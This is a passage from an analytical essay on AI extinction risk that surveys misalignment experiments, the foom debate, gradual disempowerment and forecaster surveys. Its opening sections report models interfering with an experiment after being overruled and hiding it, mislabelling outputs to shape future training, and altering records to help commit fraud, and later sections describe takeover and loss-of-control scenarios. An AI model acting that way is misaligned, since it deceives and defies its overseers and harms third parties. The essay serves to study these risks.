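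In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran newer models through new scenarios, usually 20 times each. In one scenario, an AI agent at a laboratory had objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and managers had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The other models hid their interference in only one of 220 runs, but several often interfered openly.

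These models were not indifferent, at least on the surface, since their stated reasons were moral objections. The same is true of another experiment, in which something like concern for others led Claude Mythos Preview to deceive the people it worked for. Models had to label whether a second model had followed its instructions. The second model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was that it had not. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when told that the correct label would be used to train future models out of refusing, and 16.7% of the time when told that the correct label would protect the refusals.

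The models' behavior in a fraud scenario came closer to indifference. The founder of a failing company asked an agent to help mislead investors and tidy up the records. DeepSeek V4 altered records that could serve as evidence in all 20 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The two models that complied apparently gave little weight to the investors' losses. But GPT-5.5 refused to invent the board's approval in one run, and in another it warned the investors even though the founder didn't want it to. It seems to have given the investors' interests some weight in some runs and hardly any in others.

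Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, so their rates don't estimate how often models behave this way in real use. Some models may also have detected that the situation was artificial. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs.

### Coherent or erratic?

A paperclip maximiser would be dangerous partly because it is so consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether real models fail consistently or erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

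error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent error, and variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but all of it comes from variance, because its average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

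The researchers gave science questions, programming tasks and safety questions to models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, usually repeating each one at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their errors became, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had a mixed effect. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, more erratic on the hardest.

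Hägele and colleagues also tried to build something like Hubinger and colleagues' learned optimiser on purpose, by training networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving steadily towards it. From these results, Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

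If they are right, extinction through indifference becomes less likely, because the machine would probably lose its way before it had killed the last survivors. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they did not think the training had rewarded the wrong thing. They warn that when training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to account for most of the error as models improve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems cover such a case, in which the objective leaves out something people care about. Averaging several attempts also reduced the variance, which was roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts. Actions in the real world usually can't be undone and retried, but a very capable machine could work out a plan many times before acting on it.

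### Care or the appearance of care

On the more hopeful reading of these experiments, a model learns some version of human concern from human writing. People mostly write as though other people matter, and a model that learns to write like a kind person may also learn some of the kindness. If the assistant's behaviour does come from a kind character learned this way, a more capable version might leave people alive for the same reasons a decent person would. Very little concern might be enough if Christiano is right that sparing people would take few of the AI's resources.

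A harsher reading is that the model has only learned to sound concerned, since a system can understand kindness very well without being kind. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a possibility between the two readings, in which an assistant assembled from fragments of many writers inherits some of their values but also values things that nobody intended.

Some evidence supports the harsher reading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it without removing it. GPT-4o models that seemed well behaved on ordinary questions gave bad answers again when the prompt resembled the code in their training. Similarly, when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios much like the blackmail test, it scored better on that test but not on a broader set of tests for misaligned behaviour.

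Other results from the same work are more encouraging. Training on examples in which the assistant behaved well lowered misalignment from 22% to 15%, but examples in which it also gave ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which the assistant advised users on ethical dilemmas worked about as well as a far larger set of scenarios modelled on the tests, even though the conversations looked nothing like the tests. A model that had only memorised the right response to each test should not have benefited much from those conversations, so this is some evidence for a general disposition, though not for anything the model feels.

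Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views of what lies behind the assistant character. On one, an alien agent plays the character for its own purposes and could stop. On the other, the network is like a simulation engine with no aims, and all the goals belong to the character. They mention an experiment that fits neither view neatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide between a pleasant task and a harmful one. It chose the result that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, even though it was writing as the user. The model showed no such preference before post-training. The assistant's preferences had apparently spread to the rest of the network, but Marks and colleagues do not think such results settle the matter.

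On the second view, goals come from characters, so Marks and colleagues argue that dangerous behaviour should arise from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. A superintelligence with those traits might kill everyone, but it would be closer to a tyrant than to a paperclip maximiser. Indifference would still be possible, since human writing contains plenty of callous people, but people should no longer expect it by default.

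### From present models to a superintelligence

Current models show that the first step in the argument is sound. Training can produce goals that nobody chose, and a narrow change in training can alter a model's behaviour far outside the area its developers meant to change. Both happen with current methods, so anyone who expects those methods to work safely in a much more powerful system has to explain what would be different.

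These tests are a poorer guide to how a superintelligence would treat people once it no longer needed them. A model in the tests could blackmail one person or spoil one experiment, but none could take over the world and keep it. Bostrom's warning that a machine's good behaviour while it is weak proves little therefore applies to these models. Their misbehaviour is also hard to extrapolate, since a more capable model might be better at recognising that the scenario was fictional.

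Training methods may also change. Networks that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, without copying human games, became better than any person, and they contain no human character to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would make goals that don't come from a human character more likely, especially in work no human character has ever done, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. Post-training grew substantially in 2025 without making their account noticeably less accurate, but they think it plausible that the account will become much less useful. An AI that learned mainly from its score in those factories would resemble the CoinRun agent more than a chatbot. There is therefore more reason to fear indifference if superintelligence comes mostly from reinforcement learning than if it grows out of today's assistants.

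## Must an AI catastrophe be sudden?

In the early stories, the catastrophe is over before anyone can react. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so a machine that was good enough at it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and people would be too slow to take part or intervene. Yudkowsky's plan for a "seed AI" relied on this process, which writers on AI often call "foom".

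How sudden a catastrophe would be depends on how long each round of AI improvement takes. Suppose an AI needs 12 months to design its successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. Ten rounds then take just under two years, and the last five take about three weeks in total. But if each round takes 10% longer than the one before, because the easy improvements have already been made, ten rounds take nearly 16 years.

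### Hanson's objections

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson compared the self-improving AI to an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson pointed out that people have always used tools to make better tools. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

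The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build rapidly improving tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and the tools never seemed to make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

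Hanson also asked what lets one competitor get far ahead of the rest. Leaks make this harder, because rivals can copy what they learn about the leader's work. He thought leaks were the main reason that farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated all the others.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not because of recursivity and the advantage that each win gives in the next contest. A better computer mouse saves its designer some time, but a better AI researcher can take over the designing itself. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build up more of an advantage than human teams with good tools.

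### AI research in late 2026

AI now noticeably speeds up AI research. The research organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

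AI helps with some research tasks more than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly hold back the rest. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast.

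A doubled pace amounts to foom only if the acceleration feeds on itself. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Others expect more obstacles. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

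This evidence counts against Hanson's comparison with Engelbart, because the new tools do seem to make their builders much faster at improving the tools. But the process doesn't look much like the early picture of a machine improving itself alone. Large companies are doing the work, and OpenAI reports that people still set the research priorities and that computing power limits the pace. A sudden takeover looks more plausible than it did in 2008, but AI may still spread through the economy for years first. Several writers have argued that this slower path could also end badly.

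### Christiano's two stories

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) thought that catastrophe would probably not come from one powerful system surprising its makers. He described two other scenarios, which he called a "whimper" and a "bang".

In the whimper scenario, AI is much better at goals that people can measure than at goals they can't. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a system can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. It can't learn by trial and error whether electing Alice would create the kind of society Bob wants. A police force could use AI to reduce reported crimes, first by preventing crime and later by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures.

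For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems get more complicated, people need AI to do this too, and that AI also has a measurable target. Investors still own profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing their money is having the effects they want. Christiano expected people to really get richer for some of this time, and thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

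The bang begins with AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce them because a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well and seem harmless. Many such systems end up running companies, police forces and government offices. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some of them to fail, which worsens the disturbance and causes others to fail. Once people could no longer recover from a collapse of this automation, the systems would gain more by competing for control of what is left than by continuing to behave well.

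He also describes a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated systems.

Christiano added that if AI improved fast enough, the same problems would play out inside one laboratory, and his expectations would look more like the stereotype. He now takes that possibility very seriously. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In September, he put the risk of losing control within a year at 4%, though the two questions may not be identical.

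Christiano is also worried about the leaks that Hanson found reassuring. Leaks make it harder for one project to dominate the world, but he argues that if China stole a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that does not require any AI to seek power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice help, but even a government that holds no elections has to keep enough people healthy and cooperative if it needs soldiers and taxpayers.

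The economy depends on people as workers and as customers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy coffee because they earn money by doing useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose the income, and firms have less reason to produce what people want. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors. The change might be hard to predict, because wages could rise while AI was taking over some tasks and collapse only when few tasks were left for people.

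Culture has so far depended on people to carry it. Harmful ideologies can spread, but one that destroys its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems also create ideas and pass them on, an ideology could flourish without keeping any human community alive. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a cultural pattern that machines helped to preserve. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile character called Sydney. People wrote about it online, later models were trained on their writing, and even models from other companies can now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.

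States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons. Governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that limit and the threat of revolution.

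Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food and shelter even as the economy grows quickly.

### Many small harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes the familiar "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster, from an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper compares accumulative risk to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a major effect.

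Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make germs more dangerous. None of these problems would end civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, financial markets collapse, and people who no longer believe anything they hear cannot cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

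The harms in this scenario start in many places and spread through particular connections, as when a power failure causes a market crash, whereas a superintelligence would be a single source of harm with access to almost everything. Kasirzadeh argues that research on present harms such as surveillance and fraud is therefore also research on existential risk.

### How much depends on the machine?

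| Scenario | AI it requires | Source of the indifference | How people might die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | One superintelligence | The machine's goals | The machine or its industry kills them |
| Christiano's whimper | Many systems that can out-argue and outplan people | Targets that leave out what people care about | Christiano describes no mass death |
| Christiano's bang | Many capable systems that seek influence | The machines' goals | Automated services break down |
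| Gradual disempowerment | AI that beats people at almost every job | Competition between firms and between states | People lose access to land, energy and food |
| Accumulative risk | Many systems, none superintelligent | None needed, since some of the harm is deliberate | Society collapses and wars spread |

Only a sudden takeover needs a superintelligence from the start. Gradual disempowerment may still end with one, because machines that did nearly every job better than people would come close to the usual definition of superintelligence, at least collectively. It differs from a sudden takeover mainly in that no single machine has to defeat humanity, and people hand over each piece of control because doing so seems useful at the time.

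A market has no goals, so it can be indifferent only in a loose sense. But it can affect people much as an indifferent superintelligence would if nobody in it gains by keeping them alive. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. An AI that ran a company well for its shareholders could still help to put everyone else out of work.

The process resembles what Bostrom called a whimper, in which competition slowly erodes what people value. Bostrom's whimpers happen to a posthuman civilisation, though, while this process could start with present-day companies and governments.

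### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe scenarios in which each harm makes the others worse and societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People who lose their jobs or fear losing them may strike, form parties, demand new laws or refuse to use the technology. They may also act well before machines can replace them, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

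Both Christiano and Kulveit's group expect opposition to be weak. Christiano thought that countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing the problem in one part of society can move it to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would no longer depend on employers, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

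These replies show only that resistance might fail. The tobacco industry delayed regulation for a long time, but many countries eventually restricted smoking. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can still intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. But Jedlička's objection isn't entirely comforting, because he expects the struggle over AI to bring major social conflict. A backlash might stop the slow decline or turn into a civil war.

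Another objection is that people would keep the legal power to reverse all this. They would own the AI companies, directly or through pension funds, and they could vote. Christiano answers that owners have little power if their advisers control what they know, and generals have little if their weapons don't respond to orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports the claim about influence, but the aristocrats did not starve, and some of their descendants still own the land.

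Better AI might also help people keep control. An adviser that really served its owner would presumably warn them that they were losing influence, and could help large groups negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates of this kind as one remedy. So the disagreement depends partly on whether people can trust the advice. If they can't, gradual disempowerment is harder to separate from the older problem of misaligned AI.

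### From lost influence to deaths

In all these accounts, the step to extinction is the least developed part. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why it would kill subsistence farmers who depend little on those connections. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of people. Her definition of existential catastrophe includes an unrecoverable decline, so she doesn't need to show that humanity would die out, but a claim about extinction would need further argument.

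Kulveit and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for scarce resources. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, where widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford what they need to survive.

An invented example shows how people could become richer and still go hungry. Suppose people receive all of the world's income, which is 100, and spend 10 renting the land that grows their food. AI then raises total income 1,000 times, to 100,000, but people's share falls to 1%. They now have 1,000, ten times what they had before. If AI businesses want the same land for power stations and data centres, and its rent rises in line with total income, the land costs 10,000 to rent and people can afford only a tenth of it.

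This outcome depends on who owns the land. People who owned their farms could refuse to sell, as long as courts and police protected their property. A government could also reserve farmland for food, which would cost very little relative to such a rich economy's income. Everyone would die this way only if every owner and every government were unwilling or unable to protect even a few thousand people. One country that protected its people would be enough to prevent extinction, unless the damage was global, as it would be if the new industry overheated the planet.

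Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. He expected the causes to be pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three, and thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. His account depends on automated industries that can sustain themselves without people. It therefore ends much like the sudden takeover, with machines that keep expanding after people can no longer stop them.

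A slow catastrophe would be harder than a bomb or a plague to separate from ordinary political and economic dangers. It would begin with competition between firms and states, as arms races and pollution often do, and people would die of hunger, war or environmental damage. AI would still add something new, because no earlier economy or army could keep running after it stopped supporting the people in it. But that difference would matter most near the end. In the early years, people trying to prevent the catastrophe would mostly be arguing about wages, taxes, land ownership and control of the police.

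## How do forecasters rank AI against the other risks?

In 2008, 2020 and 2022, forecasters ranked AI first or joint first among possible causes of human extinction. They disagreed widely about how likely it was, and some thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. AI's rank therefore depends on whether the question is about mass death or extinction.

### Who answered and what they counted

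The oldest figures come from an informal questionnaire filled in by participants at the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median, or middle, answer to each question. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and because they expected biases such as overrating dangers that are easy to imagine.

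Toby Ord's figures are one philosopher's judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, so his numbers are likely to be higher than estimates of extinction alone.

Hadshar reports that 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. The others were experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. Participants argued in teams, revised their forecasts in four stages and could win prizes for good written explanations.

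The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

| Forecast | Who answered | What they counted | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
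| Oxford, July 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% | – | – |
| Panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people dead within five years, by 2100, if AI progresses rapidly | 10% | – | – |

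The drop from 5% in 2008 to 0.38% in 2022 mostly reflects who answered, so these rows do not show a trend. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most. All the rows except the last also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed on 31 October 2022.

None of the surveys had a question about indifference. The 2008 questionnaire covered people killed by "superintelligent AI", whatever its motives, and the tournament question covered extinction caused by AI for any reason. Ord's category, "unaligned artificial intelligence", is the closest match, but it would also include a hostile machine. For anyone who accepts these numbers, they are upper limits on the chance of extinction from an indifferent superintelligence.

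### From catastrophe to extinction

A survey that asks about both catastrophe and extinction gives a rough value for *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction:

*e* ≈ chance of extinction / chance of catastrophe

In the 2008 forecasts, the closest category to a global catastrophe was an event that kills at least a billion people. In the 2022 forecasts, it was the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

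| Survey | Risk | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction / catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 2008 | Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 2008 | Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 2008 | Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 2022, superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| 2022, superforecasters | Asteroids and other natural dangers, except disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
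| 2022, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| 2022, superforecasters | Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2022, superforecasters | Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| 2022, AI experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The 2022 superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. They apparently weren't very worried about AI in general, but they thought that if it did kill a large share of humanity, it was much less likely than a nuclear war to leave survivors, perhaps because an AI could keep looking for anyone left.

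The conference participants had a similar view of the two risks, although they gave much higher numbers. In both surveys, the ratio for AI is about ten times the ratio for nuclear war. This is the surveys' best evidence that forecasters see AI as distinct on the completeness test, though it shows only what they believed.

The ratios are less exact than they look, because each one divides a group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe, and the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters give a catastrophe a 1%, 4% and 10% chance, and give extinction a 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.2% chance. The medians are 4% and 0.2%, which makes the ratio 5%, but the forecasters' own ratios are 50%, 2.5% and 2%. For the same reason, the 100% for AI in 2008 does not mean that the participants were sure a superintelligence that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

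The thresholds differ too. A billion deaths was about 15% of the world's population in 2008, and the questionnaire set no five-year limit.

The pathogen figures need extra caution because, unlike the nuclear and AI figures, they did not come out of months of argument. The tournament's funders worried that discussing engineered diseases might spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers left those questions out of the tournament and asked them once afterwards, in a separate questionnaire that most participants answered.

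The superforecasters' answers for earlier dates are harder to interpret. Their ratio for AI rises from 1% by 2030 to 4% by 2050, which would make sense if they expected later systems to be better at reaching the last survivors. But their ratio for nuclear weapons also rises, from 0.2% by 2030 to 2% by 2100, for no equally obvious reason. Some of the probabilities are so small that people may not have a firm sense of them. For example, the superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million.

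### What did the 2026 panel expect?

The 2026 panel made its forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
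| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of this risk that each expert attributed to AI, then took the median, which was 67%. Calculating the shares first avoids the problem with the 2022 ratios. Assuming slow progress, with AI remaining an assistant, AI's share was about 30%, so even these experts would rank it behind the other dangers combined.

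The panel's written explanations show that its members disagreed about what a catastrophe without AI would be. Those who gave AI a high share argued that AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. The others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

This dispute affects the two-thirds figure. Suppose that in 2060 a government starts a nuclear war after an AI system misreads its radar. The panel was asked about catastrophes that AI directly causes, and reasonable forecasters could disagree about whether this war counts. If every army uses AI by then, a forecaster who counts all such wars will attribute nearly all of the total risk to AI, even if nuclear war is no more likely than before. This is the same double-counting problem, and we can't tell from the published medians how much of AI's share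 comes from it.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, one that causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panel members most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires a superintelligence. Some thought that disasters on this scale would prompt governments to introduce protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity.

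The institute's summary gives no figure for extinction, so the panel's forecasts cannot be used to update the 2022 ratios of extinction to catastrophe. Multiplying the panel's 10% chance of catastrophe by the old ratios of 18% and 25% would give about a 2% chance of extinction, but those ratios came from a different group, before four years of rapid progress in AI.

### Superforecasters against experts

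The AI experts in the 2022 tournament thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The tournament rewarded participants for persuading each other, but after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's mind (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, half of them sceptical about the risk from AI and half concerned. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the concerned group said they changed their estimates because of the attention AI was getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4,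 not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and about whether killing every human would still be difficult for an advanced AI.

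The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad in that time. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about timing.

Forecasts about distant questions, such as extinction by 2100, can't be checked yet, so the tournament's organisers scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. Those who did best at this tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. But superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' answers, which may show only that they knew each other's opinions well.

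By mid-2025, the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against the outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat the public. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change.

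Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in clean technology.

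The AI experts have therefore earned some extra trust about how fast AI will advance, but not automatically about whether it will kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks.

Faster AI progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be cheap AI able to replace human labour entirely, or AI that changed the economy just as much. On that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Learning that such AI was coming would therefore narrow the relative gap between the groups, but the experts' estimate would still be six times as high.

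The tournament's experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### The warnings of September 2026

Some people who work at AI companies now give higher numbers than the tournament's experts did. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" this decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

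Hubinger's figure is more than three times what the AI experts gave in 2022 for the whole period to 2100. Coxon gave no probability, and "could kill" is compatible with a wide range of numbers. His post is mainly evidence about what his colleagues thought.

Critics accused the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. This accusation doesn't fit Coxon very well, because he left about two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. The timing makes it more likely that he was sincere, but not that he forecasts well.

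In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks but told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. The 2022 forecasters would have agreed with him, since even the AI experts gave extinction by that date a 0.02% chance. Hubinger might not disagree either, because the decade he refers to runs to 2036.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, rejects the warnings. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. That summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI had hacked the software company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun blamed badly designed containment and said that the agents had done exactly what people asked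 of them. His explanation would not reassure someone worried about indifference, since an indifferent machine might also do what it was told without regard for other consequences.

Axios quotes LeCun as calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The 2022 superforecasters would have agreed, since they gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance by 2100, about ten times the chance they gave to extinction from AI. But a nuclear holocaust would probably leave survivors, so AI could still be the more likely cause of extinction even if LeCun is right.

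### Are these numbers worth anything?

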